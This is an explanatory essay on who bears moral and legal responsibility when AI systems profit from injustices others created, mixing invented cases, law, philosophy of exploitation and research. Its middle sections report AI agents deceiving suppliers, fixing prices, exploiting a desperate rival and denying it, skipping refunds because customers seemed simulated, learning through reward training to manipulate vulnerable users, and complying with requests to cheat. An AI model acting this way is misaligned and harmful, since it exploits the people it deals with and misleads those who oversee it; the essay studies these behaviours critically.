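# Who is responsible when an AI system profits from harms that others created

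## The problem: profiting from a harm that someone else caused

Companies now give AI systems measurable targets, such as a lower purchasing bill or more income from lending, and let the systems work out how to meet them. Some methods are profitable only because someone else has already wronged the people involved. A supplier may be cheap because it holds back its workers' pay. A borrower may accept a bad loan because a hospital has just billed her for treatment she never had. The company using the system gains money it would not otherwise have had, even though it did not create either situation and often nobody there told the system to look for one.

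Philosophers have long argued about people who gain from wrongs they did not commit, and courts have long dealt with people who help a wrongdoer or buy from one. AI systems complicate the question of responsibility because the choice that connects a company to the victims may be one that no human made or even noticed.

### Two invented examples

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, called the buying agent, a retailer needs one million units of a product and has been paying $10 for each. It tells an AI agent (software that plans and carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) to cut that cost. The agent runs on a model that another company built. It compares suppliers and moves the order to one that charges $8, reducing the bill from $10 million to $8 million. Of the $2 million saved, $0.8 million comes from real efficiency, such as better machines and less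 waste. The other $1.2 million is wages that the supplier withheld from its workers, who cannot afford to quit because they borrowed heavily to pay the recruiter who found them the job. Nobody at the retailer knew about the debts.

If the supplier had paid its workers in full and changed nothing else, it would have had to charge $9.20. That is still less than $10, so the agent might well have moved the order anyway. Only part of the retailer's saving therefore came from the withheld pay. The example assumes that the supplier passes on all of that pay, so the workers' loss and the retailer's tainted gain are both $1.2 million. A real supplier would probably keep some of it.

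The second case is the loan agent. A hospital sends patients bills they do not owe and hands the unpaid ones to debt collectors. A lender uses an AI system from a software company to decide whom to approach, when, and at what price. The system's goal is income from loans. It learns from past results that people accept more expensive loans just after a collector first contacts them. It approaches 5,000 of the hospital's patients at that moment and charges each of them $180 more than similar borrowers pay, for a total of $900,000 extra. Nobody at the lender gave the system any information about the hospital, and the system did not need information about whether the bills were valid.

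### The parties

Both agents are optimizers, AI systems that search for whatever best meets a measurable goal. The term doesn't imply malice or understanding. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents back to the people who run them, gives the example of an agent instructed to reduce the number of customers who cancel. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. The paper classifies this as "unintentional harm", meaning harm by an agent whose operator did not seek it. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the operator is still responsible. This agent causes the first harm itself, whereas in the two cases above someone else did.

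The original wrongdoer is the person or institution that created the harmful conditions before the AI system used them. In the buying case, this is the supplier, along with the recruiter who sold the jobs, and in the loan case it is the hospital. The deployer is the company that puts the system to work and sets its goal, here the retailer and the lender. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the model or system, here the model company and the software company. The victims are the workers and the patients.

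Background injustice means unjust circumstances that exist before a deal is made and weaken one party's position in it, as the recruitment debt and the wrongful bills do here. Exploitation means taking wrongful advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person agrees to the deal and gains from it. A patient getting calls from a debt collector may be glad of the loan and better off with it, even with the extra $180. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a deal wrong.

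The cases differ in ways that affect almost every later judgement about them. The retailer never deals with the workers, and the wrong against them continues while the orders come in. The lender deals with the patients directly and collects the $180 itself, but the hospital had already sent the bills and would have sent them even if the lender had never existed. The lender's $900,000 is also a second loss, separate from whatever the hospital wrongly demanded.

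### Creating an injustice and taking advantage of one

The philosopher Erik Malmqvist distinguishes creating an injustice from taking advantage of one that already exists. The supplier creates an injustice by trapping and underpaying its workers. The retailer takes advantage of it by paying the low price that results. A person can do either without the other. A cruel employer may go bankrupt without anyone gaining, and a buyer may profit from misery it did not cause.

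The distinction between creating an injustice and taking advantage of it matters because a deployer is likely to say first, "we did not cause this." If true, that answers the charge of creating the injustice, but not the charge of taking advantage of it, which presupposes that the injustice already existed. The distinction does not show that taking advantage is the lesser wrong, or that it is always wrong. Most people in rich countries own something that an underpaid worker made, and few would call every such purchase exploitation.

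Profiting from a harm can also turn into contributing to it. A retailer that places one order without knowing that its supplier withholds pay is taking advantage of the supplier's conduct. If the retailer places growing orders for a year because of the same low price, it gives the supplier a reason to keep withholding pay, and perhaps gives the supplier's rivals a reason to start. The retailer is then helping to keep the injustice going. The loan agent would start contributing to the harm sooner if the lender began paying the hospital for early notice of which bills were going to collectors, since the hospital would then earn money from sending them.

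### Three questions

Responsibility has a moral and a legal sense. People are morally responsible for something when others may fairly blame or praise them for it, or ask them to account for it. They are legally responsible, or liable, when a court or regulator can order them to pay, to stop or to accept a penalty. People often have one kind of responsibility without the other. The owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for the damage it does even if she took every care, and a retailer that suspects abuse but chooses not to ask about it may deserve blame without breaking any law.

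A second division is between backward-looking responsibility, which assigns blame or liability, and forward-looking responsibility, which assigns a task. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of each. A developer who gave too little thought to the risk that a system would discriminate against Black people is responsible for the resulting damage, and a start-up is responsible for complying with data protection law and the EU's AI Act. Buddeberg adds a further sense, the obligation to justify one's conduct to the people it affects. In this sense, the retailer owes the workers an explanation of why it was paying $8, even if it owes them nothing else.

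Buddeberg draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to describe a problem with thinking only about blame. If responsibility is only individual liability, people can excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, pointing to those they work for, or saying that competition left them no choice. A purchasing manager at the retailer could offer all three excuses, and each might be true.

Three questions about the buying agent and the loan agent therefore need separate answers:

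- **Who did wrong?** This asks for blame, and it depends on what each party did, knew and could have found out.
- **Who must repair?** This asks who should make good the workers' $1.2 million or the patients' $900,000. It arises from the past, but the answer may include people who are not to blame. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith may have done nothing wrong and still have to give it back.
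- **Who must prevent?** This asks who should stop the next case. It depends heavily on who is able to, whatever that party's share in the last one.

The supplier, the retailer and the model company may each bear a different responsibility. The supplier plainly did wrong, but it may have no money left to repair the harm. The retailer may be blameless for the first order and still hold $1.2 million that, on one view, belongs to the workers. The model company gained nothing from the withheld wages in particular, but if it supplies hundreds of retailers, it may be able to prevent more harm of this kind than any one of them could.

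Dividing responsibility this way is ordinary. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of road traffic, where the car maker is responsible for the technical safety of the car, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the condition of the roads. Problems arise when people treat an answer to one question about responsibility as an answer to all of them. For example, the hospital sent the bills, but that does not explain why the lender should keep the $900,000.

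### Why the AI system is not a fourth party

Companies have argued that an AI system is itself responsible for what it does, and the same argument could be made here because the agent chose the supplier and the loan system chose the patients. When a chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. As MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

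Current law treats an AI system as a tool, which cannot be liable for anything. In England the fullest account comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body that explains how existing law applies to new technology. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, and the Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026. The starting point, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is that AI systems have no legal personality, so courts must allocate responsibility among those who do. The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), but still concludes that AI cannot be liable in its own right. The statement is not law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability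 clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

California's legislature reached a similar result by barring a defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* reads those three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the maker of the underlying model to the business that deploys the product. If the patients sued in California, neither the lender nor its software company could argue that the system chose them on its own. Either could still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence of the hospital's fault. The statute leaves open how to divide the blame among the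 people and organisations involved.

Officials elsewhere have also treated an AI system's output as part of the business behind it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, which the court described as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, complained that companies use human-sounding language about agents to shield themselves. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" This was his stated view, not a rule. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) also describes a difficulty that the law professor Paul Ohm raised in the US Senate, which is that some laws require a person's intent. The main federal hacking statute,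 for example, applies to those who "intentionally access" a computer, so if an agent breaks in without anyone having meant it to, there may be no one a prosecutor can charge under it. Any law against exploitation that requires intent would have the same problem with the loan agent.

Several US states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having enacted such laws, with bills before other legislatures. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, and its sponsor wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The essay accepts that aim but objects that the laws have no expiry date or scientific review, arguing that a ten-year limit would serve the same purpose.

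Buddeberg reports that most philosophers who write on the question also exclude AI systems, on the grounds that they lack what responsibility requires: freedom, the capacity to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality, which roughly means having attitudes about one's own and other people's attitudes. These claims are about the systems themselves, whereas a legislature can grant legal personality to anything it chooses, as it does to companies. The law professor Lawrence Solum told Spokane Public Radio's *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (2026) that the law could recognise AI persons for limited purposes, but that today's models do not have the capacities of a moral being.

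*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), however, argues that ways of holding an AI itself accountable will be useful, especially when it causes harm and has no identifiable owner. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, has a related concern about "liability gaps", harms for which no person or company is liable. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Commission judged in its 2025 paper that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but that the idea may need discussing now.

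The strength of the dissent depends on whether the AI system has an owner. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that classifies AI systems by ownership and danger, as medieval English law did with animals. Low-risk systems with a clear owner are like Pomeranians, and riskier ones under human control are like pit bulls. The owner is responsible for the damage in both cases. Copied and modified open-source models are like foxes, which people largely tolerate. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, and existing law may leave their victims with no one to sue. The buying agent and the loan agent both fit the dog category, because each has a company that set its goal and kept the proceeds, and another that supplied it. Making the agents liable would not help the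 workers or the patients, because the agents own nothing to pay them with.

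## How an AI system comes to exploit a harm nobody told it to look for

The buying agent searched for low prices, not for indebted workers, but a supplier can offer a low price by withholding pay. A system that compares suppliers only on price will therefore tend to pick those that push costs on to other people, even if it has no information about how any of them operates.

### Why choosing on price selects for hidden harm

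Suppose each supplier's price per unit is

*p* = *c* − *s*

Here *c* is the honest cost, what the supplier would have to charge if it paid everyone what it owes them, and *s* is the cost it pushes on to victims. For the $8 supplier, *c* is $9.20 and *s* is $1.20. A supplier with an honest cost of $8 and no victims would look identical to the agent, because the agent sees only the price, *p*.

Now suppose that *c* and *s* vary independently from one supplier to the next, that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that they average $10 and zero. The average price is then $10, and a supplier's discount is the amount by which its price falls below that. With normal distributions, the expected value of *s* rises in a straight line with the discount. The slope of the line is the covariance of *s* with the discount, divided by the variance of the discount (variance measures how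 widely something is spread, and covariance how far two things move together). Because *c* and *s* are independent, the covariance is simply var(*s*) and the variance of the discount is var(*c*) + var(*s*). So:

expected share of the discount that comes from *s* = var(*s*) / (var(*c*) + var(*s*))

If the variances of *s* and *c* are in the ratio 3 to 2, the share is 3/5, and a $2 discount comes with $1.20 of hidden harm on average, as in the buying agent's case. Roughly, whichever of the two varies more between suppliers accounts for more of a low price.

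This is an average, so a particular $8 supplier may be entirely honest. The formula also measures only how much worse than average the chosen supplier is likely to be. If every supplier in a region withheld the same amount of pay, var(*s*) would be zero and the formula would give zero extra harm for the discount, even though every supplier there would be abusive.

Searching more widely makes the problem bigger. The cheapest of 10 suppliers is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean price, and the cheapest of 1,000 is 3.24 below it. If prices have a standard deviation of $1.30, the results are:

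| Suppliers compared | Expected discount, in standard deviations | Expected discount | Part that is hidden harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $3.26 | $1.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $4.21 | $2.53 |

The share stays at 60%, but the amount roughly doubles. For an order of a million units, moving from 10 suppliers to 1,000 would increase the victims' losses by about $1.3 million.

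A human purchasing manager who looked only at price would get the same result from the same list. But a person can rarely compare 1,000 suppliers, and may learn of the harm from a factory visit or a rumour. An AI agent can compare them all every week while no one at the retailer looks at anything except the total saved.

The model assumes, among other things, that costs are independent, which they rarely are. Badly run factories may squeeze their workers harder to survive. With a correlation of 0.5 between *c* and *s*, hidden harm makes up 70% of the discount, but prices are closer together, so the expected discount from ten suppliers falls to $1.43 and the hidden part to $1.00. If well-run factories squeeze harder instead (a correlation of −0.5), hidden harm makes up 57% of a larger discount, or $1.39 of $2.44.

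Audits that halved the spread of *s* would cut its share to 27% and the hidden harm from ten suppliers to about $0.40 a unit. If suppliers can fool the audits, the paperwork would change but *s* would stay the same.

Some suppliers charge less because their goods are poor, so differences in quality also add variation to the price. If quality varies as much as honest cost does, the share due to *s* falls to 3/7, or 43%. But poor goods hurt the retailer itself, so it has a reason to insist on a minimum standard, and a strict enough standard removes that variation and pushes the share back up towards 60%. If mistreated workers also make worse goods, though, the standard would screen out some of the abuse too.

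The figure for 1,000 suppliers is the least reliable because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, which has no upper limit, while no employer can withhold more than the whole wage.

### Learning who will say yes

The loan agent comes to target the patients by learning from past results instead of comparing prices. Suppose that 1 person in 50 normally accepts an expensive loan, but 1 in 10 does so just after a debt collector's first call. A message sent just after that call brings in five times as much on average, so a system that maximises income will shift its messages to that moment.

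In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting in an experiment. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

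The researchers then made only some users easy to influence, by hinting in their background descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when just 2% of users were like this, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

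The users in that study were language models, and the hints about them were in plain text, so vulnerable people were easier to find than they would be in real life. The researchers respond that the result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful responses. That assumption seems modest, and a lender's system would have far more data on each person than a few lines of description.

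Later work has found that AI models can target users without being told to and without any special training. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) ran 325,000 experiments on 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for a user. Given identical requests, eight of the models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when the user had told them to find the cheapest option, and they could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Larger models did no better, and the effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

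The people who lost out were the better-off, and the agents had no profit to make, so this isn't the kind of exploitation the loan agent carried out. It is still relevant to the loan agent because the effect of hiding information depended on which details Mireshghallah hid. Hiding the financial details removed most of the difference. Hiding other personal details left the difference in place, and for insurance could widen it by up to 40%, because the agents relied more on the remaining clues. A lender that deleted patients' medical information but kept the date of a collector's first call would probably have changed very little.

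### Meta and the scam advertisers

The best-documented commercial case concerns advertising. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, based on internal documents, that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The company estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. About $7 billion a year came from advertisements that Meta's systems rated as higher risk.

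In this report's terms, the scammers are the original wrongdoers and Meta is a deployer that earns money from what they do. Its system resembles the invented cases. Meta personalises advertising, so users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them. Nobody has to tell such a system to find gullible people, because a click is a sign of interest and the people interested in a scam are its likely victims.

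The other feature was a deliberate policy. Meta banned advertisers only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Below that threshold, it charged suspicious advertisers higher rates, which it called "penalty bids". Higher rates should drive some scammers away, but they also bring in more money from those who stay. The documents show that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% by 2027, but also that it told managers in the first half of 2025 not to take enforcement steps that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue.

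Meta disputes the estimate. It told Reuters that the figures were "overly inclusive", according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The $16 billion was a projection, and it covered banned goods as well as fraud. But a fall in user reports doesn't show how much Meta still earned from scams, and its objection to the total doesn't apply to the 95% threshold or the higher rates.

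Meta's position is worse than the retailer's or the lender's in one respect, because its staff had measured the problem and estimated the income from it. Meta also delivered the scams to the victims, so it contributed to the harm as well as profiting from it. The case is useful here mainly because it shows a real optimizer directing scams at the people most likely to fall for them, on an enormous scale, as a by-product of ordinary personalisation.

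### Agents running businesses

Advertising systems rank and recommend, but newer agents also negotiate, buy and sell. Researchers have begun to study how these agents behave when money is the only measure of success. The longest series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. A companion test, *Vending-Bench Arena*, puts several models at the same location, where they can email and trade with one another. The models are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so the tests show how they behave under strong encouragement.

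In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour in an Arena game. When a rival business run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under the name Owen ran out of stock, Opus wrote, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It sold Owen goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to a summary by Claude World. It also organised a price-fixing agreement among all the competitors. Futurism adds that Opus had deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

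The sale to Owen resembles the buying and loan cases. The agent had a general goal, noticed someone in a weak position and charged more because of it, though nobody had told it to look for weakness. But running out of stock is bad luck or bad management rather than an injustice, and many people would consider it ordinary commerce to charge a desperate business rival more.

Later models have varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reports that the model still sometimes fixed prices but no longer lied about refunds or used supply to control rivals' prices. It also earned much less, partly because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in June, reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship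 where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but still proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Across six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

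The September results suggest that profit does not require this sort of conduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the highest earner to date was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515 and never lied. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it still lied to suppliers. In one email it cut each price it had paid by about a fifth and presented the lower figures as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these were not memory errors.

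Other studies have found that an agent's behaviour depends on its situation as well as its model. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target, varied the model running one of them, and found that whether misconduct occurred depended on the other party as well as on the agent that proposed it. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose businesses were losing money, which happened often in its simulation. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, and the available ways to recover were often harmful, including dark-web activity. Anthropic's researchers tested organisations made up of AI agents on 12 simulated consulting and software tasks and found that these organisations did better on business measures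 but worse on ethics, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

These results warrant caution. Many of the studies are small, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, notes that the work on collusion often uses only two agents and a fixed set of permitted moves. Models also often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and it might have treated real customers better. But an agent that works through supplier emails may not be able to tell a real business from a simulated one.

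Vending-Bench also has no one in the workers' position. Its agents deal with suppliers, rivals and customers, and the tests do not cover why a supplier's prices are low. The closest thing to a test of harm to bystanders is *HarvestBench* (2026), which measures whether agents in a harvesting game will accept a loss to avoid killing animals in their way. Some models ran the animals over even when they would have lost nothing by avoiding them, and models that reasoned more were no more likely to spare them. An experiment with two suppliers, identical except that one underpays its workers, would be simple to build and would address the question about the buying agent much more directly.

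### What people ask for when they only set a goal

So far the person giving the instruction has been innocent, but some managers may know roughly where a saving will come from and prefer not to say so.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how the way people instruct a machine affects their honesty. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported the results. They earned one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 people in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

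About 95% of those who reported die rolls themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules for the machine, about 50% among those who chose its training data, and about 15% among those who only set a goal. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, which discourages them from cheating. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the lie obvious, whereas turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine.

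The 15% depends on how the researchers defined cheating. They counted anyone who moved the dial at all away from full accuracy as cheating at least partly, though someone who chose the middle setting may not have clearly intended to lie. But the finding also held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. A larger difference from the buying agent's task is that the die game offers no honest way to earn more. A retailer can cut its costs honestly, so telling an agent to cut costs is not in itself a request to cheat anyone. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a bare profit goal suits people who would like a dishonest result without having to ask for it. Whether setting such a goal makes a manager complicit is a separate moral question.

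Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and machines respond to instructions to cheat. When participants wrote their requests in ordinary language, they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans, but the machines complied more often. About half of the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. The compliance rate was 98% for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 79% for Llama 3.3. A manager who wants something dishonest done normally needs an employee willing to do it, and these models removed most of that obstacle.

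Among the warnings then tested, a general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than a specific ban on misreporting the die, placed right after the user's request. These models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current ones behave. The finding that general principles work less well than specific bans is harder to dismiss, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 could name the rule against price-fixing and then look for a way around it.

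### What a developer and a deployer can foresee

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected something of that kind to happen, even if they could not have named the victim or predicted each step. By that standard, a developer and a deployer could each foresee different parts of the two invented cases.

A developer selling business agents in late 2026 should expect that one of them may exploit somebody's weak position when told to maximise money, because published tests have caught several leading models doing so. The developer also has reason to know that behaviour can change sharply between versions, as it did from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and, in the other direction, from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. A retailer that upgrades its agent may therefore get different behaviour from the same instructions, and only the developer can test for this before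 release. Ready-made tests are starting to appear. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), for example, introduced EconSafeBench for agents that make economic decisions. But the developer can't foresee that this particular supplier withholds pay, and it may not even know that the retailer buys from that supplier.

The retailer knows the product, the goal it set, how many suppliers the agent compared and how far the winning price was below the others. It can also estimate what the product should cost. If materials, energy, legal wages and a normal profit come to $9.20 a unit even in a very efficient factory, efficiency can't explain the remaining $1.20 gap when a supplier charges $8. The estimate wouldn't reveal the recruitment debts, but it would give the retailer a reason to ask how the supplier can charge so little. That reason becomes stronger as the agent searches more suppliers,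 because larger searches tend to find lower prices and the expected hidden harm grows with the discount. A buyer that searches 1,000 suppliers but inspects as if it had searched 10 is ignoring an added risk that it could estimate with a short calculation.

The lender only had to compare its own loans by date and price to see that its system was approaching people just after a collector's first call and charging them $180 more than similar borrowers. It could therefore have foreseen that the system would find people in distress, and that it would charge them more, because its goal was income. The false bills were much harder to foresee. The lender's loan records don't show whether a patient owes the hospital money, and the lender would have found out only by asking patients why the collector had called.

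## What is wrong with taking advantage of an existing injustice

Even if the lender had foreseen everything its system would do, it could point out that each patient accepted her loan. Nobody threatened her or hid the price, and she may well have been better off with the loan. The supplier's defence is weaker because, although its workers keep coming to avoid the worse outcome of losing the job, they never agreed to go without part of their pay. Withholding that pay is wrong on almost any view. It is harder to say what could be wrong with a deal that both sides accept and gain from, when one of them would have refused it but for an injustice.

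Malmqvist and Szigeti give a typical case in *Exploitation and Joint Action*. A woman leaves her country to escape poverty and has few ways to earn a living in the new one. An elderly man offers her housework and tells her that the work will be hard and the pay very modest. He can dismiss her whenever he likes. She accepts because she has no better option. He pays her much less than other providers would charge. He did not make her poor, and he has not lied to her. Most people still feel that he is treating her badly, but philosophers disagree about why.

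### Unfair terms, disrespect and domination

Alan Wertheimer argues in his book *Exploitation* (1996) that exploitation is wrong because its terms are unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), he defines a fair price as what the thing would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By this test, the man exploits the woman if he pays her less than she would get in such a market.

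John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant could sell corn for more in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, because the higher price was the going rate there. But he thought that if anchors normally sell for £100, a seller may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because the captain will have to pay it.

A simpler test for exploitation, asking who gains more, gives strange results. If a hiker lost in the desert values her life at $1 million and pays a stranger $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves it, she gains $999,000 and the seller gains at most $1,000. By this test, she is exploiting him.

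It is hard to decide which pressures Wertheimer's test should exclude. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that doesn't seem unfair. If a thief took her lunch, the higher price looks worse. So it may be impossible to say which pressures are unfair without first saying which situations are unjust.

Ruth Sample thinks the wrong is disrespect. People in need have a claim on our concern, and an exploiter treats their need as a chance to make money. She thinks we can fail to respect people by neglecting what they need for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or putting a price on something that nobody should sell. It is hard to say how much a buyer must pay to avoid the first of these. A customer buying one apple from a poor stallholder surely does not have to pay enough to meet the stallholder's needs for a year, or even for a day.

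Nicholas Vrousalis thinks the wrong is domination. The man has power over the woman, she does what he wants because of that power, and he uses it to enrich himself. Suppose he raises her pay to the fair market rate but can still dismiss her on a whim. Wertheimer would not object to the price, but Vrousalis could still object to the arrangement, because he thinks exploitation does not require unfairness. Richard Arneson replies that it is difficult to see what is wrong with using someone's weakness if the terms are fair, as when a sandwich seller makes money from other people's hunger.

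Benjamin Ferguson argues that, on the best theories of fair exchange, nearly every transaction is somewhat unfair, and usually nobody can tell which side is getting too much. If unfairness were enough for exploitation, almost everyone would be an exploiter and there would be no one in particular to blame. He therefore counts an unfair gain as exploitation only if the person who gains believes, or ought to have believed, that it wrongs the other person.

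Ordinary usage favours a mixed account. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs, from "not at all" to "maximally" exploitative. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ratings were especially high when the power came from an injustice. Disrespectful attitudes mattered much less, which is a problem for Sample's account if she is describing the everyday concept. But the survey can only show how people use the word, not whether they are right to condemn what they apply it to.

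All these accounts focus on a deal between two parties. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for often defining exploitation this narrowly and treating structural injustice as irrelevant to what makes it wrong. On Gabriel Wollner's alternative account, a structure exploits when someone's position in it means she has to take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. That describes the buying agent's market rather well if the lowest prices there come from withheld pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, though, that a social system can make people vulnerable without itself gaining from this. The gains go to particular people and companies, and we still have to work out what each of them did wrong.

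### Is using an injustice enough?

On Hillel Steiner's view, one party exploits another when a previous injustice causes it to gain more from their dealings, and the other to gain less, than they otherwise would have. It doesn't matter who committed the injustice. An employer who can pay $2 an hour only because somebody else unjustly removed the worker's alternatives is exploiting her, but he wouldn't be if the wage were that low only because of an ordinary surplus of workers.

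This fits the lender well, but profiting from an injustice can be innocent. Matt Zwolinski imagines an arsonist burning down a house and a contractor rebuilding it at the normal market price. The contractor would have had no job without the crime, yet he exploits nobody. Wertheimer's example of an unjust firing raises the same issue. Suppose one firm wrongly dismisses a bookkeeper and another, which had no part in it, hires her at the usual salary. The second firm has gained a good employee from an injustice. If instead a worried neighbour paid her generously to do accounts he could have done himself, he would benefit too, but it would be perverse to call him an exploiter.

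In each of these cases the injustice brings the two parties together but doesn't worsen the victim's terms. A defender of Steiner could therefore say that his test already excludes these cases, because the contractor charges what he would have charged after an accidental fire. Sample has more trouble with them if taking advantage of an injustice just means making money from its results. She needs to explain why the contractor respects the homeowner but the man who hires a housekeeper cheaply doesn't respect her, and the obvious explanation is that the contractor's terms are fair.

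Exploitation also does not always require an existing injustice. Zwolinski's other example is a traveller stranded in the desert through her own bad planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. Defenders of the historical view can reply that justice requires us to rescue people however they got into danger, so the rescuer's threat to leave is itself the injustice. Or they can reply that people who cause their own trouble have less to complain about. The second reply is hard to accept when the price is everything the traveller owns.

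### Profit that keeps the injustice going

In *Taking Advantage of Injustice* (2013), Malmqvist argues that anyone who uses a structural injustice to make a profit becomes complicit in perpetuating it. On this view, a deal can be wrong because it helps the injustice continue, even if the victim could not get better terms elsewhere.

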